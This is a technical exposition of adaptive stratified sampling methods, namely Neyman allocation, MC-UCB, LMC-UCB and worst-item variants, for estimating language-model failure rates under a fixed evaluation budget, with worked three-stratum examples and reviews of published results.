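# Adaptive stratified sampling for estimating AI failure rates under a fixed evaluation budget

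## Failure rates, strata and Neyman's optimal allocation

Adaptive stratified sampling is a way to estimate an average from a limited number of measurements. A researcher divides a population into groups, called strata, takes some measurements in each, and uses the early results to decide where to take the rest. The theory comes from the social surveys of the 1920s and 1930s. Researchers in numerical integration later built algorithms that learn the best way to divide the measurements among strata while sampling. Evaluators of language models have since adopted the idea because they also pay for each measurement, which requires running a model and judging its output.

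An evaluator often wants to estimate a model's failure rate, the probability that its output counts as a failure when the prompt comes from a stated distribution. Each call consists of one query to the model and the judgement of its output. The evaluator has a budget of n calls and must decide how to divide them among different kinds of prompt.

### The rate and its ingredients

A failure rate is defined over a prompt distribution, which specifies how often each kind of prompt occurs. An evaluator might take this distribution from a month of a chatbot's traffic. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in its publication AI 800-3. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. The failure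 rate here is of the generalized kind, because the sampled prompts are used only to estimate performance on prompts outside the sample.

It also needs a judgement that turns each output into a 1 (failure) or a 0 (pass), and the choice of judgement can change the measured failure rate a lot. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports results for 9,000 outputs per model, on 90 prompts, under three definitions of failure. The strict one counts only harmful outputs, the medium one adds cases where the model did not refuse, and the broad one adds gibberish as well. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, which is a failure only under the broad definition. Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse 14.14% of the time, which is not a failure under the strict definition. Sampling cannot correct a poor definition, so everything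 below takes the judgement as given.

A failure probability, unlike a list of bad outputs, can be used to estimate how many failures to expect in deployment. The same paper does this by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries. At a rate of 0.0057, a million queries would produce about 5,700 failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes using such estimates to guide deployment decisions, at a time when hundreds of millions of people use these models.

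The obvious way to estimate the failure rate is simple random sampling. The evaluator draws n prompts from the distribution, runs the model on each, and reports the share of failures. This estimate is correct on average. Its variance, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true rate p, is p(1−p)/n. With p = 0.0057 and 2,000 calls, the evaluator expects about 11 failures, and the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.0017, about 30% of p.

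### The stratified estimate

Now suppose the evaluator can sort prompts into K non-overlapping strata before running the model, perhaps by topic. Stratum k has a weight w_k, its share of the prompt distribution, and a failure rate p_k of its own. The overall rate is the weighted average

p = Σ w_k p_k.

The evaluator makes n_k calls in stratum k, with prompts drawn at random from within it, and records the share of failures p̂_k. The stratified estimate puts these shares together with the same weights:

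p̂ = Σ w_k p̂_k.

Each p̂_k is unbiased, so p̂ is too, for any choice of n_k that gives every stratum at least one call. If the weights are accurate, the evaluator can therefore give a rare kind of prompt ten times its proportional share of calls without biasing the result, because the weights correct for the oversampling.

The variance takes three short steps. A single pass/fail outcome in stratum k has variance σ_k² = p_k(1−p_k), and σ_k is the within-stratum standard deviation. Averaging n_k independent outcomes divides that variance by n_k. Multiplying the average by the constant w_k multiplies the variance by w_k². The calls in different strata are independent, so the covariances vanish and the pieces simply add:

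V = Σ w_k²σ_k²/n_k.

Differences *between* strata do not appear in this expression. Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, the standard textbook, draws out the extreme case: if every member of a stratum had the same value, the estimate would have no error at all, however much the strata differed from one another. (Cochran works with finite populations, where a correction enters because the sample uses up part of the population. The correction vanishes when each call is a fresh draw from a distribution.)

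The formula also applies outside language models. Carpentier and Munos (2012), in *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples*, use it for integrating a function from noisy evaluations. They point out that it is the variance of the estimate when the numbers of calls are fixed in advance. If an algorithm chooses those numbers based on what it has seen, the same expression is no longer exactly the variance. They call it the pseudo-risk in that case and still use it to measure performance.

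### Dividing the budget

Two simple rules can be used without knowing the σ_k. Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the calls equal to its weight, n_k = w_k n, and has variance Σ w_kσ_k²/n. Equal allocation gives each stratum n/K calls and has variance K Σ w_k²σ_k²/n.

Neither is generally the best. To find the split that is, write each product w_kσ_k as (w_kσ_k/√n_k) × √n_k and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares:

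(Σ w_kσ_k)² ≤ (Σ w_k²σ_k²/n_k) × (Σ n_k) = V × n.

So no allocation can bring the variance below (Σ w_kσ_k)²/n. The two sides are equal exactly when w_kσ_k/√n_k is proportional to √n_k, which means that n_k is proportional to w_kσ_k. This is Neyman allocation:

n_k = n × w_kσ_k / Σ w_jσ_j, with variance (Σ w_kσ_k)²/n.

A stratum earns calls by being large or by being unpredictable.

The same rule follows from considering how much one more call would reduce the variance. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) show in *TS-Neyman* that raising the count in stratum k from n_k to n_k + 1 lowers the variance by exactly w_k²σ_k²/[n_k(n_k+1)]. Starting with one call in every stratum and always placing the next call where this reduction is largest gives the best possible whole-number allocation at every budget. This avoids the fractional calls that the formula above usually produces. Carpentier and Munos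 still use the fractional version as a benchmark, since no fixed allocation has a lower variance.

Calls do not always cost the same. A long conversation takes more computation than a single question, and a borderline output may need a human judge. If a call in stratum k costs c_k and the total spending is C = Σ c_k n_k, the same inequality, with √(c_k n_k) in place of √n_k, gives

n_k proportional to w_kσ_k/√c_k, with variance (Σ w_kσ_k√c_k)²/C.

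Cochran proves the rule this way, and Morikawa and colleagues derive the same target from the marginal gain per unit of cost. Because the rule divides by the square root of cost, making a stratum's calls four times as expensive only halves the number it gets relative to the other strata.

The formula is named after Jerzy Neyman, a statistician then working in Warsaw. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, Neyman (1934) mainly criticized the hand-picking of "representative" districts. He also dropped a restriction that the British statistician A. L. Bowley had kept, that samples should be proportional to the sizes of the strata. Neyman's proof rearranges the variance into three terms instead of using Cauchy–Schwarz. Only one of these terms depends on how the sample is divided, and it is zero when each stratum's sample is proportional to its size times its standard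 deviation.

The Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow (also spelled Chuprov) published the optimal allocation result in 1923, before Neyman did, and derived it using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as Seneta records in *Chuprov, Aleksander Aleksandrovich*. Neyman acknowledged Tschuprow's priority in 1952. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history published by Statistics Canada, adds that Tschuprow's paper came to light only after Neyman's had appeared. In *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, Fienberg and Tanur (1995) call an oversight the "kind interpretation" of Neyman's failure to credit Tschuprow. They attribute the greater influence of Neyman's paper to its practical instructions for survey-takers, whereas Tschuprow's treatment was abstract and far from any application.

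### Three strata and 2,000 calls

An invented example makes the sizes concrete. Suppose that 90% of the prompts a model receives are ordinary requests, and it fails on 0.1% of them. Another 9% touch on sensitive subjects, and there it fails 2% of the time. The remaining 1% are adversarial, meaning deliberate attempts to get round its safeguards, and these succeed 30% of the time. The overall failure rate is

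0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.0057.

More than half of that total comes from the adversarial 1%.

The standard deviations are √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0316 for ordinary prompts, 0.14 for sensitive ones and about 0.458 for adversarial ones. Multiplying each by its stratum's weight gives 0.02845, 0.01260 and 0.00458, which add up to 0.04563. An oracle, meaning a hypothetical evaluator who knows all three standard deviations in advance, divides the 2,000 calls in proportion to these products, giving 1,247 to ordinary prompts, 552 to sensitive ones and 201 to adversarial ones.

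| Allocation | Ordinary | Sensitive | Adversarial | Variance × n | Standard error | Failures expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 1,800 | about 180 | about 20 | 0.00567 | 0.00168 | 11 |
| Proportional | 1,800 | 180 | 20 | 0.00476 | 0.00154 | 11 |
| Equal | 667 | 667 | 667 | 0.00297 | 0.00122 | 214 |
| Neyman (oracle) | 1,247 | 552 | 201 | 0.00208 | 0.00102 | 73 |

Because the variances in that column are multiplied by n, their ratios hold for any number of calls. To match the oracle's precision at 2,000 calls, simple random sampling would need about 5,440 calls, proportional allocation about 4,580 and equal allocation about 2,850. If each adversarial call cost four units and every other call cost one, the best split of a 2,000-unit budget would be roughly 1,133, 502 and 91 calls.

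Equal allocation does surprisingly well here because it happens to sample the small, unpredictable strata more heavily, as the optimal allocation does. Cochran gives a similar example with real data, in which the 1930 population of 64 large American cities is estimated from a sample of 24. One stratum holds the 16 largest cities and the other the remaining 48, and the variance among the largest is nearly ten times as great. The standard error is 2.365 million with simple random sampling, 1.372 million with proportional allocation and 1.044 million with equal allocation, which takes twelve cities from each stratum. Neyman's rule, applied to Cochran's figures, gives 12.2 large cities and 11.8 smaller ones, so equal allocation did best because it matched Neyman's allocation to the nearest city.

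With other failure rates, equal allocation can do worse than simple random sampling, which uses no strata. If the three weights stay the same but the failure rates are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, equal allocation still uses two-thirds of its calls on a tenth of the prompts. These rates don't justify that, and the variance is 2.4 times that of simple random sampling.

### Measuring failures and finding them

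Neyman allocation can send most of the calls to a stratum where failures are rare. In the table, the oracle gives 62% of its calls to the ordinary prompts, where only one or two failures are expected. Equal allocation finds about three times as many failures as the oracle but produces a worse estimate. Using all 2,000 calls on adversarial prompts would find about 600 failures but provide no information about the other 99% of the distribution.

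The ordinary stratum gets so many calls because its weight is large. An error in its failure rate carries over almost in full to the final estimate, while an error of the same size in the adversarial rate is divided by a hundred. A high failure rate does not by itself justify more calls. The standard deviation of a pass/fail outcome is highest at a rate of one half and falls to zero at either end, so if the model failed on *every* adversarial prompt, an oracle would make only the one call there that every stratum needs, whereas someone searching for failures would make all their calls there.

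Some evaluators want to find failures rather than estimate how often they occur, and they need other methods. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts from prompts that have already had a brief evaluation and ranks the unresolved ones for deeper sampling, to uncover failures that the first pass missed. The paper distinguishes this from allocating effort to estimate performance, a category in which it includes approximate Neyman allocation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains that a search for extreme failures can show where and how a model fails, but does not give the probability of that region under an independently chosen distribution of prompts. Without that probability, evaluators cannot estimate how many such failures to expect in a million queries.

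### How much there is to gain

The differences in the table come from two separate sources, and a little algebra pulls them apart. For simple random sampling,

n × V = Σ w_kσ_k² + Σ w_k(p_k − p)².

The second sum measures how far the strata's failure rates lie from the overall rate. Proportional allocation removes it and leaves the first. In the example that saves 0.00090 out of 0.00567, about 16%. Neyman allocation goes further and subtracts

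Σ w_k(σ_k − σ̄)², where σ̄ = Σ w_kσ_k.

This is the spread of the standard deviations around their weighted mean, and here it removes another 0.00268, or 47% of the original variance. If all the σ_k were equal, it would be zero and Neyman allocation would be the same as proportional allocation. In the altered example, with failure rates of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the standard deviations range only from 0.46 to 0.50. The oracle's advantage over proportional allocation is then about 0.05%, which is too small to justify building an adaptive algorithm.

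Failure rates are promising in this respect because rates near zero can differ by large factors, but the strata's standard deviations differ by much less. When p_k is small, σ_k is close to √p_k, so a stratum that fails a hundred times as often should get only about ten times as many calls relative to its weight. In the three-stratum example, the adversarial prompts fail 300 times as often as the ordinary ones, but their standard deviation is only 14.5 times as large.

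At the favourable extreme, every failure falls in one stratum with weight 0.01, and an oracle that knew this would need a hundredth of the calls that proportional allocation needs. Published savings can be much smaller. In a test on the question set MMLU-Redux, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found that equal and proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error to 90.9% and 91.4% of that of uniform sampling. Neyman allocation with standard deviations guessed from a smaller model reduced it to 83.7%, close to what an oracle achieved on the same strata. That saving of about a sixth is worth having, though it is much smaller than the 63% in the invented example.

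### Standard deviations that nobody has yet

Neyman's allocation requires knowing the σ_k. For pass/fail outcomes, σ_k = √(p_k(1−p_k)), so anyone who knows σ_k and knows that failures are in the minority in each stratum can solve for p_k. The weighted sum of the p_k is the failure rate, so an oracle that knows the σ_k can compute the failure rate without making any calls.

Rough values of the σ_k are often good enough. If the evaluator in the three-stratum example guesses half the true standard deviation for the adversarial stratum and gets everything else right, the variance is less than 5% above the oracle's. But if the guess is a twentieth of the true value, the adversarial stratum receives 11 calls and variance times n rises to 0.00548, which is worse than the 0.00476 from proportional allocation. Neyman warned in 1934 that a wrong adjustment can do more harm than no adjustment. He thought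 proportional sampling was the best general advice for surveys whose later uses nobody could foresee. The same reasoning applies to an evaluator who wants to judge the same outputs for several unrelated kinds of failure, since each kind has its own set of σ_k.

Outside knowledge is sometimes enough to guess the standard deviations. Kadane, in *Optimal dynamic sample allocation among strata*, describes planning an audit of a government database in which the variances and relative costs of the strata were not too hard to guess. The standard deviations may well be too hard to guess for a new language model. Neyman suggested estimating them with a preliminary enquiry, and evaluators have adopted this approach more or less unchanged. *Position* (2025) treats each benchmark question as a stratum of equal weight, queries the model a few times on every question to estimate the standard deviations,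 and divides the remaining queries by Neyman's rule. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does much the same for human audits of model outputs, with a pilot of ten from each stratum where the stratum is large enough. Ten identical verdicts would make the estimated standard deviation zero, so the procedure adds half a success and half a failure to each pilot. Ten passes in a row then give an estimate of 0.21. This is far too high for the ordinary prompts in the example, which are almost certain to produce ten passes in a row and have a true standard deviation of 0.032.

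A larger pilot would make that estimate more accurate, but it would use more of the same 2,000 calls, and the evaluator would have to allocate those calls before knowing which strata should get them.

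## MC-UCB: learning the variances of fixed strata while sampling

An evaluator can use an adaptive algorithm, which updates its estimates of the σ_k as outcomes come in and uses them to allocate later calls, instead of fixing the size of the pilot in advance. In 2010, Pierre Etoré and Benjamin Jourdain published one that works in rounds, each following Neyman's rule with standard deviations estimated from the earlier rounds. They proved that the split of calls across strata converges to the oracle's as the budget goes to infinity. In 2011, Carpentier and Munos pointed out in *Finite-Time Analysis of Stratified Sampling for Monte Carlo* that this result does not show how many rounds to use, or how long to make them, with a finite budget.

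Varun Grover's 2009 master's thesis describes an algorithm, GAFS-WL, that places calls one at a time. In the version that Carpentier and Munos tested, it first makes √n calls in every stratum. Each later call goes to the stratum with the largest w_kσ̂_k/n_k, where σ̂_k is the estimated standard deviation and n_k is now the number of calls made there so far. Under Neyman allocation this ratio is the same in every stratum, so the stratum with the largest ratio is furthest behind its share.

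The √n compulsory calls are meant to stop the algorithm from dropping a stratum after too few results, but √n can itself be too few. With a budget of 2,000 calls, each stratum gets 45. In the three-stratum example, the model fails on one ordinary prompt in a thousand, so there is a 96% chance that all 45 ordinary prompts pass. If they do, the estimated standard deviation is zero, the ratio stays at zero, and the algorithm makes no further calls in a stratum where the oracle would make 1,247.

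### Adding a margin to each estimate

Carpentier and Munos replaced the compulsory calls with a margin for error. Their algorithm is MC-UCB, short for Monte Carlo Upper Confidence Bound. It makes two calls in every stratum and then repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. Compute σ̂_k from the n_k outcomes seen so far in each stratum.
2. Add a margin b/√n_k. The sum is an upper confidence bound, a value that the true σ_k is very unlikely to exceed.
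3. Multiply by the stratum's weight and divide by n_k, which gives the index B_k = (w_k/n_k)(σ̂_k + b/√n_k).
4. Make the next call in the stratum with the largest index.

The number b depends on the range of the outcomes and grows slowly with the budget n. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the journal version, *Adaptive Strategy for Stratified Monte Carlo Sampling* (Carpentier, Munos and Antos, 2015), gives b = 2√(5 log n), which is 12.3 for 2,000 calls.

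We can see how the index behaves by working through a few rounds by hand, using b = 1 for simplicity and the weights from the three-stratum example, 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Suppose the first two ordinary prompts and the first two sensitive prompts pass, while one of the first two adversarial prompts fails. The estimated standard deviations are then 0, 0 and 0.707.

| Calls so far (ordinary, sensitive, adversarial) | Ordinary index | Sensitive index | Adversarial index | Next call |
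|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.3182 | 0.0318 | 0.0071 | Ordinary (passes) |
| 3, 2, 2 | 0.1732 | 0.0318 | 0.0071 | Ordinary (passes, as do the next six) |
| 10, 2, 2 | 0.0285 | 0.0318 | 0.0071 | Sensitive (fails) |
| 10, 3, 2 | 0.0285 | 0.0346 | 0.0071 | Sensitive (passes) |
| 10, 4, 2 | 0.0285 | 0.0225 | 0.0071 | Ordinary |

The failure raises the estimated standard deviation of the sensitive stratum from 0 to 0.577, so its index goes up even though it has just received a call. Without the margin, the first row would be 0, 0 and 0.0035, so all 1,994 remaining calls would go to the adversarial stratum, and the evaluator would report a failure rate of zero for the other 99% of prompts.

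The margin prevents this because a stratum's index doesn't change while it receives no calls, and calls to the other strata drive their indices towards zero. In the table, the adversarial index stays at 0.0071. If the ordinary prompts keep passing, their index falls below that after 26 calls. MC-UCB acts as if each stratum were as variable as the data still allow, so a stratum with no failures in two calls keeps a high index until more calls lower it. Bandit researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. In a bandit problem, a gambler must choose repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts.

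Carpentier and colleagues also prove that, as long as every estimate is within its margin, stratum k gets at least about half of (w_k n)^(2/3) calls. For 2,000 calls in the example, that guarantees about 73 ordinary, 16 sensitive and 4 adversarial calls. When a stratum has no variance, MC-UCB makes on the order of n^(2/3) calls there, whereas GAFS-WL makes about √n. Carpentier and Munos acknowledge that GAFS-WL is likely to do better in such cases.

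### Pseudo-risk and the actual error

Carpentier and Munos judge an algorithm by its pseudo-risk, Σ w_k²σ_k²/n_k, computed with the final n_k. The pseudo-regret is the pseudo-risk minus (Σ w_kσ_k)²/n, the variance under an oracle allocation, which is fixed before the first call using the true value of every σ_k.

Write u_k for the share of calls that stratum k actually received and λ_k for its share under Neyman allocation. A little algebra then gives

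pseudo-regret ÷ oracle's variance = Σ (u_k − λ_k)²/u_k.

The differences are squared, so small errors in the allocation add very little variance to the estimate. Giving a stratum far too few calls adds a lot because u_k is also in the denominator.

The GAFS-WL example shows why the pseudo-risk differs from the actual mean squared error when the n_k depend on the outcomes. If all 45 ordinary prompts pass, the algorithm stops there and estimates a rate of 0 instead of 0.001. The squared error from that stratum is (0.9 × 0.001)², or 0.00000081, but its term in the pseudo-risk is 22 times as large. This is because the pseudo-risk averages over all possible outcomes of 45 calls, including those where one failure raises the estimate to 2%. In those cases the algorithm keeps sampling and the estimate comes back down. This also makes the estimate biased, because further sampling corrects high early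 estimates but not low ones.

Errors in different strata can also become correlated, because a call spent in one stratum is not available to another. The total mean squared error is therefore

Σ w_k² E[(p̂_k − p_k)²] + Σ_{k≠j} w_k w_j E[(p̂_k − p_k)(p̂_j − p_j)].

The 2011 paper measured only the first sum. Carpentier and colleagues later showed that under MC-UCB the second sum is zero if every stratum's outcomes are distributed symmetrically around their mean. This isn't much help for pass/fail outcomes, which are symmetric only at a failure rate of one half. For other distributions, they proved two bounds on how much MC-UCB's true error exceeds the oracle's, both up to logarithmic factors. One shrinks like n^(−3/2) but gets worse as the smallest Neyman share λ_k decreases. The other doesn't depend on that share and shrinks like n^(−7/6). That second rate is slower than the corresponding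 rate for the pseudo-regret, n^(−4/3), and they left open whether it can be improved. Both bounds shrink faster than the oracle's variance, which falls like 1/n, so MC-UCB's true error approaches the oracle's as the budget grows.

### A worst-case guarantee and its limits

The 2011 paper showed that MC-UCB's excess is at most of order K n^(−4/3), up to logarithmic factors. In 2012 Carpentier and Munos tightened the bound on the pseudo-regret to K^(1/3)n^(−4/3) and proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor on every problem with K equally weighted strata.

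The proof of the lower bound constructs problems that no algorithm can learn quickly enough. Half of the strata have a failure rate of one half. Each of the others has a small failure rate, either μ/2 or 3μ/2, and the algorithm has to find out which. The standard deviation σ in these strata is about √μ, and telling the two rates apart takes roughly 1/σ² calls, since fewer would produce hardly any failures. But Neyman allocation gives each of these strata only about nσ/K calls, which is about the same number when σ is around (K/n)^(1/3). An algorithm that stays close to the Neyman allocation therefore has too few calls to tell the rates apart reliably, and it misjudges a fixed fraction of the strata. Each mistake adds about σ/(nK) to the pseudo-risk, so about K of them add σ/n, which is K^(1/3)n^(−4/3). For K = 10 and n = 10,000, the algorithm has to tell failure rates of about 0.5% and 1.5%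 apart with around 100 calls per stratum.

To see what the guarantee is worth, divide it by the oracle's variance:

K^(1/3)n^(−4/3) ÷ [(Σ w_kσ_k)²/n] = (K/n)^(1/3)/(Σ w_kσ_k)².

With ten strata and 10,000 calls, the numerator is 0.1. If Σ w_kσ_k is 0.046, as in the three-stratum example, the ratio is about 48. This guarantee is useless, because proportional allocation, which learns nothing, exceeds the oracle's variance by a factor of only 2.3 in that example. Reducing the ratio to 1 would take more than a billion calls. The full upper bound has an extra factor of Σ w_kσ_k, which lowers the ratio to about 2, but its constants and logarithms raise it again to at least the hundreds.

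The 2011 paper has a second, problem-dependent bound. It shrinks faster than the first, as n^(−3/2), but grows as λ_min, the smallest Neyman share, gets smaller. In the theorem, the leading term is proportional to λ_min^(−3/2). The paper's discussion gives the exponent as −5/2, but the journal version confirms −3/2 for the pseudo-regret. This bound is more useful when n is large compared with 1/λ_min. In the three-stratum example, λ_min is 0.10, and at 10,000 calls the bound is still about seven times the oracle's variance, ignoring constants.

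These are worst-case bounds and do not predict how the algorithm will perform on a given problem. In the three-stratum example with 2,000 calls and the recommended b of 12.3, assuming the estimated standard deviations are correct, the indices become equal at about 1,554 ordinary, 357 sensitive and 89 adversarial calls. The variance is then only 15% above the oracle's. Little of this success comes from learning the variances, because the margin is so wide. It is still 0.39 after 1,000 calls to a stratum, while the standard deviation of a pass/fail outcome cannot exceed 0.5. If the index consisted of the margin alone, the algorithm would allocate calls in proportion to w_k^(2/3) whatever the outcomes, and the variance would be 20% above the oracle's. That rule gives small strata more than their proportional share of calls, which helps in this example because the small strata are the unpredictable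 ones.

Carpentier and Munos tested MC-UCB on pricing an Asian option, a financial contract whose payoff depends on an asset's average price. They used five equal strata and 100,000 simulated price paths, and repeated the experiment 50,000 times. At the highest of three strike prices, proportional allocation had 3.07 times the oracle's variance. Their regret figures imply that MC-UCB's variance was about 5% above the oracle's, GAFS-WL's 6%, and that of Etoré and Jourdain's method 36%. At the lowest strike price, proportional allocation's variance was only 6% above the oracle's, and MC-UCB eliminated nearly all of that excess. Carpentier and Munos suggest that MC-UCB's small lead over GAFS-WL may be due simply to having more parameters to tune.

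Carpentier and colleagues observe that a pilot of about n^(2/3) calls can achieve the same worst-case rate, but the excess then shrinks no faster than n^(−4/3), even on easy problems. A pilot of about n/log n calls gives the faster n^(−3/2) rate on easy problems. For a budget of 10,000 calls, these pilot sizes are 464 and 1,086, ignoring constant factors. The evaluator would have to choose between them before knowing how hard the problem is. MC-UCB avoids this choice by exploring for as long as the margins require.

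### Faster learning when every stratum varies

In 2015 Carpentier and colleagues believed that the n^(−3/2) rate could not be improved for general distributions. Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, proved a faster rate under stronger assumptions. They analysed two algorithms for estimating a classifier's accuracy from a limited number of labelled examples. Explore-then-Commit spends a fixed fraction of the budget on an equal pilot in every stratum and then treats the estimated standard deviations as true. The other algorithm resembles MC-UCB but adds its margin to the variance, and places each call where it could most reduce w_k²σ_k²/n_k. Both have a pseudo-regret of order K log n/n², and Yu and colleagues show that no algorithm can achieve a lower order than K/n².

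The improvement comes from the squares in the pseudo-regret formula. If the estimated standard deviations have a relative error of about √(K/n), the shares have about the same relative error, and squaring it gives a relative excess of K/n. The first-order errors cancel because one stratum's shortfall is another's surplus. Carpentier and colleagues had bounded each stratum's shortfall separately, which doesn't use this cancellation.

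This requires the variances to stay above some fixed level and the weights to be comparable. Yu and colleagues write that their main results hold even without these conditions, but that cannot be true for all problems at once. The strata in the 2012 lower bound have pass/fail outcomes and equal weights, and they violate only the variance condition, yet every algorithm has a pseudo-regret of at least order K^(1/3)n^(−4/3) on them. The variance condition excludes failure rates near zero. Yu and colleagues also describe their algorithms as the first provably efficient ones for fixed strata with unknown variances, but MC-UCB came eight years earlier, and their paper does not cite it.

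Their two experiments compare the upper-confidence algorithm and Explore-then-Commit with simple random sampling, an oracle, and a greedy plug-in rule that has no margin. The first experiment uses ten artificial strata with accuracies drawn evenly between 0.2 and 0.9. The second uses an image classifier on the ImageNet validation set, divided into ten equal strata by the classifier's confidence. The upper-confidence algorithm did best most of the time, and the greedy rule did worst because it committed to a single stratum too early. Explore-then-Commit started well but became closer to simple random sampling in performance, even though it has the same theoretical rate as the upper-confidence algorithm.

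The artificial test provides little evidence about the value of learning the variances, because even knowing them exactly would barely improve the estimate. Accuracies between 0.2 and 0.9 mean standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.5. With equal weights, simple random sampling has on average about 20% more variance than the oracle, but proportional allocation has only about 1% more. An evaluator could get nearly all of the benefit from proportional allocation, without learning the σ_k.

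### The worst item instead of the average

All of these algorithms estimate one number, the overall rate, but sometimes an evaluator needs a reliable figure for every item. In *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* (2026), Saha, Wagde and Kveton consider a language model that may give a different score each time it grades the same response. They want to estimate the mean score of each of K responses so that the *largest* error is as small as possible. Each call adds one more score for an existing response.

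This goal changes the allocation. If n_i is the number of calls for item i, the variance of its estimated mean is σ_i²/n_i. For a total of n calls,

Σ σ_i² = Σ n_i × (σ_i²/n_i) ≤ n × max(σ_i²/n_i).

So the largest variance cannot be below Σ σ_i²/n, and it reaches that value only when all the variances are equal, which requires calls in proportion to σ_i² rather than σ_i. Neyman's rule accepts a larger variance in an unpredictable stratum when calls elsewhere reduce the total by more, but extra precision elsewhere does not help when only the largest variance counts.

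The two goals can conflict badly. In the three-stratum example, the σ² rule allocates about 9 calls to the ordinary stratum, 170 to the sensitive one and 1,821 to the adversarial one. The estimated failure rate then has the same standard error in every stratum, about 0.011, but the variance of the overall estimate is about 90 times the oracle's and 33 times that of simple random sampling.

Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, treat the two goals as cases of one problem, minimising the p-norm of the variances σ_i²/n_i. The best allocation is proportional to σ_i^(2p/(p+1)). This is σ_i when p = 1, where the objective is the sum of the variances, and it approaches σ_i² as p grows towards the worst-item case. For any finite p, their algorithm's excess relative to the oracle is at most of order log n/n, but their bound for the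 worst item is of order √(log n/n). At 10,000 calls these are 0.0009 and 0.03, ignoring constants. Learning is harder in the worst-item case because small allocation errors largely cancel in a sum, while the maximum takes the full effect of the worst one.

Saha and colleagues' algorithm, ROBIN-HOOD, first makes the same number of calls on every item. It then makes each further call on the item with the largest upper confidence bound on σ_i²/n_i. Their oracle, ROBIN, follows the same rule with the true variances. They took 1,000 prompt–response pairs from HelpSteer2, a public set of responses with human ratings. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, graded each pair 30 times from 0 to 4 on four qualities such as correctness. In the experiments, they drew scores at random from these stored grades.

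With 50,000 calls, ROBIN-HOOD's worst error was 16% to 36% lower than that of equal allocation across the eight combinations of model and quality, and at most 10% above the oracle's. When GPT-4.1 nano graded correctness, for example, the worst error was 0.451 with equal allocation, 0.300 with ROBIN-HOOD and 0.273 with ROBIN. Saha and colleagues conclude that their method needs about half as many calls as equal allocation. Their results support this in four of the eight combinations, but in the other four, ROBIN-HOOD's worst error with 50,000 calls was 6% to 22% higher than that of equal allocation with 100,000.

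Doubling the budget moved ROBIN-HOOD further from the oracle. At 100,000 calls, its worst error was 12% to 33% above ROBIN's. The theoretical guarantee that this gap stays within a fixed factor does not apply to this experiment, because it assumes normally distributed scores and a pilot of about 385 calls per item, or 385,000 in total. Saha and colleagues used a pilot of about 20 calls per item, which they chose because it worked well across their experiments. With about 11 per item, the worst error levelled off, and by 50,000 calls it was no better than under equal allocation.

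The form of the confidence bound probably explains much of this. ROBIN-HOOD multiplies the estimated variance by a factor greater than one, whereas MC-UCB adds a margin. If all the pilot scores for an item agree, ROBIN-HOOD's estimate and bound are both zero, and the item never gets another call. Suppose 27 of an item's 30 stored grades are the same and the other three are three points lower. Twenty random draws miss all three 12% of the time, and the estimated mean then stays 0.3 too high however large the budget. Among 1,000 items, one such case is enough to keep the worst error from falling below 0.3.

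*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identifies the mathematical reason. With normally distributed scores, a pilot of a given size estimates every variance to within the same percentage, however small the variance is. This fails for scores on a bounded scale, where their method would need a pilot of about 1/σ² calls to guarantee such accuracy. They therefore go back to adding a fixed amount to every estimated standard deviation, and prove that the error approaches the oracle's as the budget grows. On HelpSteer2, though, a variant without the added amount did as well or better. That test measured the squared error summed over all items, which a few undersampled items affect much less than they affect the maximum error. Their setting also includes several judges with different prices, and each item should go to the one judge with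 the lowest product of cost and variance.

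## LMC-UCB: sampling more where outputs vary while covering the whole domain

MC-UCB controls how many calls each stratum receives but places them at random within the stratum, so several may land on nearly identical prompts while other parts get none. *Adaptive Stratified Sampling for Monte-Carlo integration of Differentiable functions* (Carpentier and Munos, 2012) presents LMC-UCB, an algorithm that evaluates a function more often where it varies more and also spreads the evaluations so that no region stays empty. The L stands for Lipschitz, which describes functions whose slope never exceeds some limit.

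LMC-UCB is a method for numerical integration. It uses n evaluations of a function f to estimate the function's average over all possible inputs, where f takes d inputs, each between 0 and 1. To apply this to a failure rate, an evaluator would describe each prompt by d numbers and let f be the probability that the model fails on it.

### One random point in every cell

Cut the domain into n equal cubes and evaluate f at one random point in each. This is stratified sampling with n strata, each with weight 1/n and a single call, so the variance formula becomes

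V = Σ (1/n)²σ_i² = (average of σ_i²)/n.

For simple random sampling, the variance of f over the whole domain replaces that average. Each cube has sides of length n^(−1/d), so a function with limited slope can change by at most a constant times that length inside it. Each σ_i² is then at most of order n^(−2/d), so V is of order n^(−1−2/d) instead of 1/n.

The mean of f(x) = x over the interval [0, 1] can be estimated with 100 evaluations. The variance of f over the interval is 1/12, so 100 independent uniform points give a standard error of 0.029. Drawing one random point from each hundredth of the interval reduces the standard error to 0.00029. Independent sampling would need a million points to match that.

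Haber proposed this estimator in 1966. Chopin and Gerber (2022), in *Higher-order Monte Carlo through cubic stratification*, give a short proof of its convergence rate and note that no method converges faster across all functions with a continuous first derivative. *Speeding up Monte Carlo Integration* (2023) reaches the same rate without cubes by using nearby evaluations to predict each new one.

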